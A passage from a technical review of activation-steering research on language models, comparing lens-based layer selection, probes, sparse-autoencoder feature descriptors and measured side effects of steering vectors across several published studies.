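| Sequences | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Word changes | 4 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 88% |
| Analogies | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 74 | 100% | 100% | 92% | −2% |
| Geography | 56 | 0.1% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

The prediction failed only for geography, where lens accuracy peaked at the last layer, 25. Steering there did almost nothing, and the best layer was 22. Excluding the last layer removes the error, but the reason for excluding it comes from the same five families, so the rule needs a test on new ones. The last-layer readings are also suspicious. By definition, the lens at that layer reproduces the model's own output, so its accuracy for geography should have matched the model's 60%, but it was only 28%. Billa suggests that Gemma's last layer represents concepts differently, but it seems more likely that the recorded activation was not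 the one the output layer normally receives.

Always steering at layer 24, a late layer, worked as well as the lens rule for three of the five families. The lens rule did better only for arithmetic and geography, and for geography only with the exclusion. For two of the three tied families, Billa computed the target group's mean from three or four activations, fewer than the ten prompts the paper's guidelines recommend.

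Depth also complicates the correlations, because both lens accuracy and the steering effect rise with it. Across layers, their rank correlation was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the family. After Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled correlation over 130 pairs of layer and family was 0.51, and the correlation for geography alone was no longer statistically significant. The control removes only a linear trend, but lens accuracy in all five families stayed at zero up to layer 15 and then rose sharply. Neighbouring layers also remain dependent on each other, so there are fewer than 130 independent observations.

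Earlier work on editing facts provides a stricter control. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers that carry a fact are the best ones to edit. They located 652 facts in GPT-J with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the words that name the subject, then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then used ROME, which changes one weight matrix, to make the model give a false answer, and repeated the edit at different layers.

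The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. In variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Editing weights differs from steering, but the same regression would suit Billa's data. It gives each layer its own average effect, as Bhattarai and Alhanai's control did for separation, and measures how much more variance the descriptor explains.

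### Why the tuned lens chose worse layers

The tuned lens corrects a known weakness of the logit lens. Different layers may represent the same information in different coordinates, and the logit lens treats them all like the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore train a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

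tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output as closely as possible, and it predicts that output much better than the logit lens does. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers. A low A_lin can therefore mean that the lens has failed rather than that the concept is absent.

Yet the tuned lens identified the best steering layer only for geography. Billa's explanation is that the output layer acts on a steering vector directly, without a learned correction. That is strictly true only for a vector added at the last layer, because one added earlier still passes through the remaining layers first.

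The tuned lens's training objective may be another reason, because it lets the lens use any clue in the activation that correlates with the eventual answer, including clues the model has yet to process. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports the criticism that the lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when a prompt requires intermediate steps. The lens could therefore score highly at a layer where the answer is predictable but steering towards it has little effect. For sequences and analogies, using the lens to choose a layer gave layer 21, three layers before the one where steering worked best.

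Correlation is not the full explanation, because Belrose and colleagues found that the directions that most influence the tuned lens also tended to influence the model's output. The comparison also covers only five families in one model. In arithmetic, the tuned lens failed because it selected the last layer, and Billa's improved rule excludes that layer for the logit lens.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

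A probe can detect a concept along directions that later layers don't use. Billa found that a linear probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequence prompts, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. But Billa's description suggests that the probe separated prompts with the target answer from all the others. If so, 93% is not impressive, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have the target answer, and a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 98% of the time.

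*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence. It tests the same methods on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model towards it. The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

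| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |

Probes and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. This may be because part of a probe's direction cancels noise. Suppose the first entry of an activation holds the concept plus noise, and the second holds only the same noise. The probe (1, −1) recovers the concept perfectly by subtracting the second entry from the first. But steering along (1, −1) also changes the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference of means is (1, 0), because the noise averages out.

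Wu and colleagues also found that choosing SAE features by how well they classify texts improved detection but not steering. Later results from Jørgensen and Hansen, in *Steering LLMs?*, partly conflict with this. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by how well each feature's activity predicted the tag. They also discarded features with little effect on the model's output, but skipping this step hardly reduced performance. The chosen features steered Gemma-2-9B almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though not as well as prompting. So features that detected a concept well often controlled it too. The tags may have been easier targets than the original benchmark's concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them.

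Steering may be unable to change some properties that a probe can detect. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, a weak result given that always choosing the more common class would have scored 66.7%. None of 29 steering configurations reliably corrected the errors. The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002), although steering had so little effect that there was hardly any variation to predict. Liu also found that the vector for these errors overlapped heavily with a general difference between right and wrong answers, and that steering along this shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

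### Steering what the lens cannot read

Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens failed, but steering more often worked in those cases. Nadaf tested six models on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for prompts with 15 worked examples and for prompts with none. A task counted as readable if the correct token was among the lens's top ten for more than 10% of prompts at some layer. It counted as steerable if steering produced the right answer more than 10% of the time.

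Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both readable and steerable, ten were only steerable, three were only readable, and one was neither. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at an early layer produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens did not exceed 5.6% at any layer. In a separate count, a simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 such gaps.

The comparison favours steering, because Nadaf searched over layers and strengths for the best result. Nadaf also applied the lens to the model before steering, when it may not have been performing the task. But the vectors show that steering does not always require output alignment. Even when they steered with over 90% accuracy, passing them through the output layer gave mostly unrelated tokens. Nadaf concludes that they encode an instruction such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. Billa's vectors instead push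 towards one specific answer, so it makes sense that they work best near the output.

Most behaviours of interest, such as sycophancy, have no single word that the lens could detect. Billa steered refusal successfully in a small Llama model, but chose the layer by how well the activations for harmful and harmless requests separated, not by lens accuracy. The multiple-choice studies randomised the answer letters, so a fixed vector has to interact with the question in later layers to favour the right letter. Those studies steered Llama 2 7B successfully at layer 13 of 32. In the four models where Billa compared layers, lens accuracy was zero for the first 70% to 80% of the depth, so selecting layers by lens accuracy would probably never have led to layer 13.

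## Can an SAE's weights and activation statistics show which features steer well?

Billa's forecasts require a concept with a one-word answer, and the researcher still has to build a steering vector for it. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate vectors at once, so the researcher has to choose among them. Two 2026 studies found that statistics of the SAE can rank features moderately well, one by how much steering strength they need and the other by how cleanly they steer. But the most informative statistic differs between models, and steering with a feature that activates on a concept may do little to make the model express that concept.

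### Descriptors of a single feature

Most descriptors of a feature f start from its decoder direction d_f:

- Neighbour density, as before, is the average cosine similarity between d_f and its nearest neighbours. Duan's version, called decoder crowding, ignores the sign of the similarity, so a direction that points the opposite way also counts as close.
- Maximum cosine is the similarity to the single nearest neighbour.
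- Firing frequency is the share of text passages on which the feature is active.
- Co-activation describes which other features are active at the same time. Khan and colleagues average the correlations between a feature's activations and those of the features that fire with it most. Duan also measures how evenly the co-firing is spread over other features.
- The direct-logit footprint, d_f W_U, is the logit lens applied to the decoder direction. It lists the feature's direct effect on each token's logit. Duan uses its length and how far it concentrates on a few tokens.

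Suppose d_f is (1, 0) and its two nearest neighbours are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The density over these two neighbours is 0.7, and the maximum cosine is 0.8. Steering a crowded feature partly steers its neighbours because their directions overlap. This could help if the neighbours serve the target behaviour, but could otherwise cause side effects.

### How much strength a refusal feature needs

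Khan and colleagues tested whether crowded features need less steering strength to make a model refuse. They defined the threshold strength, α*, as the smallest of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 that raises the refusal rate on safety-related prompts at least ten percentage points above its unsteered level.

The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and α*, which is negative because features with denser neighbourhoods needed less strength. The AUROC is for separating features with an α* of 3 or less from those that needed more.

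| Model and layer | SAE size | Features | Never reached threshold | Correlation without those features | Correlation with all features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 16K | 100 | 12 | −0.288 | −0.206 | 0.610 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 16K | 100 | 27 | −0.512 | −0.222 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 65K | 100 | 11 | −0.435 | −0.394 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 16K | 75 | 2 | −0.546 | −0.523 | 0.822 |
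| Gemma-2-9B, 36 | 16K | 100 | 46 | −0.327 | −0.258 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 131K | 300 | 0 | −0.188 | −0.188 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 131K | 300 | 0 | −0.220 | −0.220 | not given |

Maximum cosine gave similar results, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.49 among the features that reached the threshold. Co-activation was uninformative, partly because 59 of the 75 features in the larger Gemma model never fired on the 99 prompts used to measure it. This seems inconsistent with the selection procedure, which was supposed to favour features that fire on such prompts.

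The correlation over all features is more relevant, because nobody knows before steering which features will never reach the threshold. At layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model, including the features that never reach it cuts the correlation by more than half. If isolation made features hard to steer, these features should be the most isolated, and including them should strengthen the correlation. Khan and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation at layer 36 of the larger model to these features' tied ranks, but 27 ties among 100 features could hardly halve the correlation at layer 22.

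Density also did not predict the value of α*. In cross-validation, which fits a regression on some features and tests it on others, R² was between −0.005 and 0.068 in the first four conditions of the table. These predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the average. At layer 36 of the larger Gemma model, R² was −0.70. Khan's group attributes the low R² values to the coarse grid of strengths. In the first condition, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold had an α* of 2, 3 or 5, and a feature that needed a strength of 3.1 would count as 5. But a coarse grid also weakens rank correlations, so it doesn't fully explain why ranking worked better than regression.

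The study also measured refusal crudely, counting a completion as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". On 160 completions that an independent judge also labeled, this method found only 57.5% of the refusals, although nearly everything it flagged was a refusal. Khan and colleagues argue that the true correlation is therefore probably stronger than they report, which would follow if the missed refusals were unrelated to the features' geometry. But if crowded features tended to produce stock phrases and isolated ones produced subtler refusals, some of the correlation would come from the method.

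At layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, near the output, the correlation disappeared (−0.125) and many completions stopped making sense. On Qwen3-8B, the correlation between density and α* changed sign, to +0.275 over all 113 features, because the 15 features that never reached the threshold tended to be crowded. Among the other 98, it was about 0.01. Khan and colleagues describe this as geometry predicting whether a feature is steerable at all. However, a rule learned on Gemma would favour crowded features, which were more likely to fail on Qwen. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the SAE's training method, BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active across a batch of text. But the Llama SAE used the same method and showed the usual negative relation.

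The clamping test mentioned earlier also means that the procedure was not wholly static. Khan's group first kept the 300 features that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. The test then removed those that changed next-token probabilities by less than 0.01 in total. This left 75 or 100 features in each Gemma condition, while all 300 passed in Llama. The correlations therefore concern features already known to affect the output, and don't show that density could find such features among the 16,000 or more in a dictionary.

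### Why crowded features might need less strength

Khan and colleagues suggest that crowded features are easy to steer because steering them also pushes activations along their neighbours' directions. To test this, they averaged the selected features' decoder directions to obtain a refusal direction. The neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine similarity of 0.129 with this direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. If this explanation is right, a crowded neighbourhood makes steering easier only when the neighbours promote the target behaviour, so being surrounded by features about cookery should not make refusal easier to induce.

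SAEs often produce such neighbourhoods by splitting one concept into several similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested whether these features steer towards the same behaviour. The usual way to build a vector from many features is to score each one by how differently it activates on positive and negative examples, then combine the highest scorers. The study replaced some of these with close neighbours of the top features, weighted by their similarity. Success rates rose in all 24 combinations of model, scoring method and task, but by only 1.4 percentage points on average. In another test, the researchers replaced the lower half of the top 100 features with a random draw from ranks 50 to 150, and some of the 32 draws steered better than the original set. Activation scores are therefore at best a rough guide to which features to include.

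### How cleanly a feature steers

A feature that needs little steering strength may still have erratic effects or many side effects. Duan tried to predict both problems for 300 features in each of four models, GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike Khan's group, Duan chose features without regard to any target behaviour, excluding only those that almost never or almost always fire. Duan then added each feature's decoder direction at strength 1 to the last token of Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some activated it barely or not at all, and some were random.

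The first endpoint, stability, measures whether steering changes the logits in the same direction on every passage. If Δᵢ is the change in all the logits on passage i and Δ̄ is the average change, then

stability = average over passages of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

A signed version drops the absolute value, so opposite effects lower the score. The second endpoint, collateral spread, is the number of later-layer features whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the length of the logit change. A feature that changes 12 later features while shifting the logits by 3.5 has a collateral spread of about 3.4. Duan counts only changes in a fixed panel of frequently active later features, so the measure covers activity inside the model rather than changes in whole behaviours.

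Duan predicted the endpoints with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for features left out of the fit. Firing frequency and activation size are simple baselines. Geometry covers the encoder and decoder weights, and the last column combines all descriptors except activation size.

| Model | Endpoint | Firing frequency | Activation size | Geometry | Direct-logit footprint | Combined |
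|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Signed stability | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2-small | Later features changed | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | Signed stability | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-70M | Later features changed | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Signed stability | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Later features changed | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
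| Llama-3.1-8B | Signed stability | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Later features changed | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The combined descriptors beat both baselines in every row. Their average advantage over firing frequency across eight endpoints was 0.39 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. The Llama average is not quite comparable with the others because Duan used a different set of endpoints for that model. One of them was the size of the logit change, which is easy to predict and is not a side effect. Without it, the advantage in Llama falls to 0.41.

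Effect size can confound these correlations, much as vector length did for difference-of-means vectors. The second endpoint in the table is the raw count of later features changed, and a larger steering effect will usually change more of them. In Llama, the decoder directions differ in length, and length had a rank correlation of 0.727 with the size of the logit change. When collateral is divided by the size of the logit change, its correlation in Llama drops from 0.63 to 0.47, which is still well above the baselines.

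For stability, Duan adjusted more thoroughly, using a linear regression to remove whatever effect size, steering strength and the feature's natural activation could explain. The correlation for signed stability stayed at 0.56 in GPT-2 and fell from 0.59 to 0.49 in Pythia and from 0.45 to 0.37 in Llama. In GPT-2, the cross-validated R² was 0.41, so the descriptors predicted both the ranking and the values. In Gemma, the correlation dropped to 0.24 and R² was negative.

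### Screening unseen features

Duan also tested whether the predictions could guide the choice of features. He fitted the regression on some of the features to predict a score that rises with stability and falls with collateral spread. He then ranked the remaining features by predicted score and steered the 25 to 32 with the highest scores and an equal number with the lowest, on passages not used in the fitting. Both steered groups were restricted to features with similar predicted effect sizes. The table gives the results for each model's main set of descriptors, which was geometry alone in GPT-2 and the combined set in the other models.

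| Model | Stability, best predicted | Stability, worst predicted | p | Collateral, best predicted | Collateral, worst predicted | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | < 0.001 | 3.49 | 4.01 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | < 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.28 | < 0.001 |

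Screening improved both endpoints only in GPT-2, and the difference in collateral there was not significant under the stricter of Duan's two corrections for multiple tests. That difference also weakened when Duan doubled the strength to 2. This matters because most features in Khan's experiments, which used other models and layers, needed a strength of at least 2 to change the refusal rate. In Pythia, the features predicted to be clean also had larger effects on the logits, which may partly explain the gain in stability.

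Comparing the best-predicted features with the worst-predicted ones also overstates the benefit of screening, since the usual alternative is to pick features without screening. Duan included a random group drawn from the features in neither extreme. In GPT-2, the best-predicted features were more stable than the random ones by 0.032, less than half the gap to the worst-predicted group. In Gemma, the best-predicted features had a collateral spread of 0.433, compared with 0.434 for the random group. Screening in Gemma therefore identified some features to avoid but did not find any with unusually low collateral spread.

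Even the best-predicted features in Gemma and Llama had a stability of only about 0.2, so steering the same feature changed the logits in quite different directions on different passages.

### The procedure transfers, but the best descriptor does not

Duan distinguishes two ways such results could transfer to a new model. In method-level transfer, the same procedure works again: compute the descriptors, steer some features, fit a regression and use it to rank the others. In mechanism-level transfer, the same descriptor governs side effects in every model. Results from the four models support method-level transfer, though only weakly in Gemma, and contradict mechanism-level transfer.

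In GPT-2, crowding was the best single predictor of how many later features changed (rank correlation 0.466). In Pythia and Llama, the best was the length of the direct-logit footprint (0.391 and 0.464). The best predictor of signed stability was the length of the encoder weights in Gemma (0.350) and the length of the decoder direction in Llama (0.366). Decoder length could not predict stability in the other three models, because all their decoder directions have the same length.

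Changing only the SAE altered the screening results. Duan repeated the Llama experiment with an SAE of 128,000 features instead of 32,000. The descriptors still beat firing frequency by 0.42 on average, but the combined set no longer produced a significant difference in stability or collateral spread. Screening by the direct-logit footprint improved stability, which it had not done significantly with the smaller SAE.

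The claim that the method transfers across models is modest, because Duan fitted a new regression for each model. Each fit required steering with some features and measuring the side effects, so the forecasts save work only when there are many more features to choose from. Kubinyi's equations for two bacterial enzymes used similar descriptors with different coefficients. In Duan's regressions, the useful descriptors also change between models, so an equation fitted to GPT-2 is of little use for Llama.

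### Are crowded features both cheaper and messier?

The overlap between neighbouring directions suggests that lower required steering strength and more side effects should be related. Khan and colleagues found the lower required strength in Gemma and Llama but left side effects for future work. Duan found more side effects in GPT-2 and lower stability in Pythia (−0.360), but did not measure how much strength a behaviour requires. Neither study measured both required strength and side effects on the same features.

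Where the studies overlap, the evidence for a trade-off is weak. Crowding alone predicted the number of later features that changed with a cross-validated correlation of only 0.17 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.05 in Pythia. Duan's Gemma features also came from layer 12 and had no particular connection to refusal, whereas Khan's came from layers 20 to 24.

The answer also depends on whether one compares features at equal strength or at equal effect. Suppose a crowded feature reaches its target at strength 2 and has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with each neighbour, while an isolated feature needs strength 5 and has a similarity of 0.15. At equal strength, the crowded feature moves its neighbours more than twice as far. When each feature has just enough strength to reach its target, the neighbours move almost equally far, by 0.8 and 0.75. Duan's correlation of 0.466 in GPT-2 comes from a comparison at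 equal strength. Khan and colleagues propose measuring side effects both at α* and at a fixed strength of 1, which would separate the two cases.

### Features that detect and features that act

People commonly choose a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. This can go wrong because steering may change activations in ways that natural prompts don't. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that natural prompts reveal how the output depends on activations only along the variation those prompts contain. Even a decoder direction that matches the right concept is not enough. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that, in a toy model with known features, a feature's decoder direction can be exactly right even though the encoder never activates the feature when the concept is present.

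Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate the two roles with a pair of scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. It needs only the weights and unsteered activations, so it is a static descriptor. The output score measures whether steering promotes the listed tokens:

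output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered), with P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here r and p are the rank and probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest, and V is the vocabulary size. Arad and colleagues compute this score on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with a large steering strength. The score is not a static descriptor, because computing it requires running the model with steering.

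In a sample of 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features scored highly on both. A layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering hard with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a layer 22 feature that had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about hair.

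When Arad's group discarded features with output scores below 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a steered text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Layer depth accounts for part of this gain, because just choosing features only from later layers raised the average to about 0.8. The test is also somewhat biased towards the score, since both count the same tokens.

Arad and colleagues discarded features with output scores below 0.1, which raised Gemma-2-9B's average on Wu and colleagues' steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9-fold) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2-fold). They report a larger, two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with the lower SAE scores that Wu's group had published. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features fell below the cutoff, and those concepts may have been harder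 to steer by any method.

### Interpretable features are not reliably better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models to test whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature and use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering performance with the same kind of ratings as Wu's benchmark. The two measures had a Kendall correlation of 0.298 across the SAEs. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

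The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was stronger when few features were active at once. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, though each figure comes from only 15 SAEs. Wang and colleagues compare averages for whole SAEs, so their results don't show whether the more interpretable features within an SAE steer better.

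They also selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token, which again requires a steered run. This at least doubled the average steering score in all three models. The percentage improvement had almost no correlation with interpretability (−0.069), and Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. But an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. If more interpretable SAEs tend to start with higher steering scores, the correlation could be near zero even if those SAEs still steer best after selection.

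### Predicting errors without correcting them

The gap between detection and steering is especially wide for features that predict a model's mistakes. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that predict when two Gemma 3 models will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across eight datasets, classifiers using feature activations at the end of the prompt separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715.

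Such features may respond to the format of a question and not to the error. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore measured how much each feature's activation depended on the correct answer's letter, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and the topic or wording. They took each feature's percentile on these four measures and rejected it if the highest exceeded 0.80. This and some further requirements reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205, of which they kept the 300 with the best predictive evidence. A static descriptor then narrowed these to 55:

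direct logit attribution = a × d_f · (u_right − u_wrong)

Here a is the feature's activation, and u_right and u_wrong are the output-matrix directions for the letters of the right answer and the strongest wrong answer. A large positive value means the feature directly favours the right letter.

The researchers then removed each feature's contribution, set it to its average or increased it, on test questions not used in the selection. Editing the selected features at the tokens of the question or the answer options changed the logit gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. It corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random features. This advantage is statistically clear but of little use for repairing errors, because 41,280 interventions on selected features made 35 wrong answers right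 and 36 right answers wrong. At the last token of the prompt, where the classifiers had achieved an AUROC of 0.715, the selected features had less effect than random ones (0.154 against 0.237).

Nourbakhsh's group also tested features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting hallucinations. These changed the gap between the answers by 1.76, more than seven times as much as random features at the same position, but did not correct significantly more errors. Of these features, 95.5% failed the check for formatting and topic in every setting where the method had selected them. Many features must fail the check because it uses percentiles, but if the four measures were unrelated, only 59% would fail in any one setting (1 − 0.8⁴). The median HalluSAE feature also fired on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the selected and random features. This difference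 may help explain why the HalluSAE features moved the logits so much, although firing frequency predicted almost nothing in Duan's experiments. A fair comparison would match the groups on firing frequency.

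## Can side effects on other behaviours be forecast?

Duan counted side effects as changes in SAE features inside the model, but people who deploy a steered model care more about changes in what it writes. Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of dozens of behaviours changes all the others, then tried to predict the results from unsteered text. Their forecasts rank side effects more accurately than the similarity between steering vectors does. But the rankings are still far less accurate than the measurements would allow, and they don't predict how large each effect will be.

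### Measuring every behaviour against every other

The 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts and scaled it to length 1. They added the vectors at a single layer in the first half of each of three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They analysed the effects of only those vectors that passed the earlier check, but measured these effects on all 67 behaviours.

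A side effect can appear only if the prompt gives the model an occasion to show it. A request for a poem, for example, gives a model little reason to refuse. The researchers therefore used 16 prompts from each of six contexts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed readable, then generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths in that range, for a total of 1,920 answers per vector.

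Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored the answers on every behaviour, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a line to the scores against steering strength. The average slope over the prompts is Mᵢⱼ, the effect of steering behaviour i on observed behaviour j. The table of all these slopes is the cross-effect matrix. To express an effect in points, they multiply the slope by wᵢ, the width of the vector's range of strengths:

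Δᵢⱼ = wᵢMᵢⱼ

If a vector's range runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and the slope is 5, the score changes by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points over the range. Because all the vectors have length 1, differences in raw vector length can't inflate the correlations as they could in the multiple-choice studies.

The measurements were fairly reproducible. Matrices from two separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first on the answers that both scored (0.93). Straight lines fit reasonably well. Tests detected curvature in 12% to 23% of cases, against 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was slight. In a small control with one random seed, random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

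The evidence that the judge's scores match human judgement is weaker. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, but started from ratings that a language model had drafted. The correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's scores reached the preset threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours. The matrix is therefore a reliable measure of how steering changes the language-model judge's ratings, but a less reliable guide to how people would perceive the changes.

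### Most side effects share one pattern

Side effects were common. After correction for multiple tests, 33% of the effects on other behaviours were significant in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen. The average vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. Most changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model volunteer more suggestions. The number of behaviours affected also varied widely between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

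One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It separates elaborate answers from terse ones, with initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching increasing together while minimal answers and punchy writing decrease. The matrices effectively contain about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled the entries.

This pattern seems to come mainly from steering rather than from the judge rating long answers higher on many behaviours at once. When the judge scored unsteered answers, the largest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. Answer length accounted for 11% to 19% of the variance in the steering effects, and the main pattern remained after the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

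Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects lay mostly outside the main pattern. This was more common for effects on safety behaviours in the Gemma models than in Qwen, where the pattern accounted for much of the change in refusal. A rule such as "longer answers mean fewer refusals" could therefore hold in one model family but not in another.

### Why cosine similarity gets some pairs wrong

A common check for side effects is to compare the steering vector with the vector for a behaviour to be protected. If their cosine similarity is high, steering should raise the protected behaviour, and if it is negative, steering should lower it. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so the check predicts the same sign for the effect of steering A on B as for the effect of steering B on A.

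Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Noise explains few of these cases. Both effects passed a stricter test in all 39 of these pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

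The first-order argument explains how this can happen, because an effect depends on the direction that is added and on the direction to which the observed behaviour responds. These two directions can differ for the same behaviour. Suppose that the steering vectors are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), and that the behaviours respond along the readout directions r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Then:

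- The cosine similarity of v_A and v_B is 0.6.
- Steering A changes B by v_A · r_B = 0.5.
- Steering B changes A by v_B · r_A = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

Both vectors work as intended, raising their own behaviours by 1 and 1.1. Their cosine predicts that each will also raise the other's behaviour, but only A does.

But asymmetry explains only part of cosine's poor performance. When the two effects in a pair have opposite signs, a symmetric measure can still predict one of the signs correctly. An ideal symmetric measure could therefore predict the sign of 87% to 91% of the effects in these two-way pairs. Cosine did much worse than symmetry allows. On behaviours left out of the fit, it explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen.

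Whitening can improve forecasts by rescaling the activations so that directions along which they naturally vary a lot count for less. Whitened cosine explained 22% and 23% of the variance in the two Gemma models but did slightly worse than raw cosine in Qwen, so one would have to measure side effects first to know which version to use. The choice of layer also matters. *ORBIT* (2026) found that vectors for the same two attributes could be nearly at right angles at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

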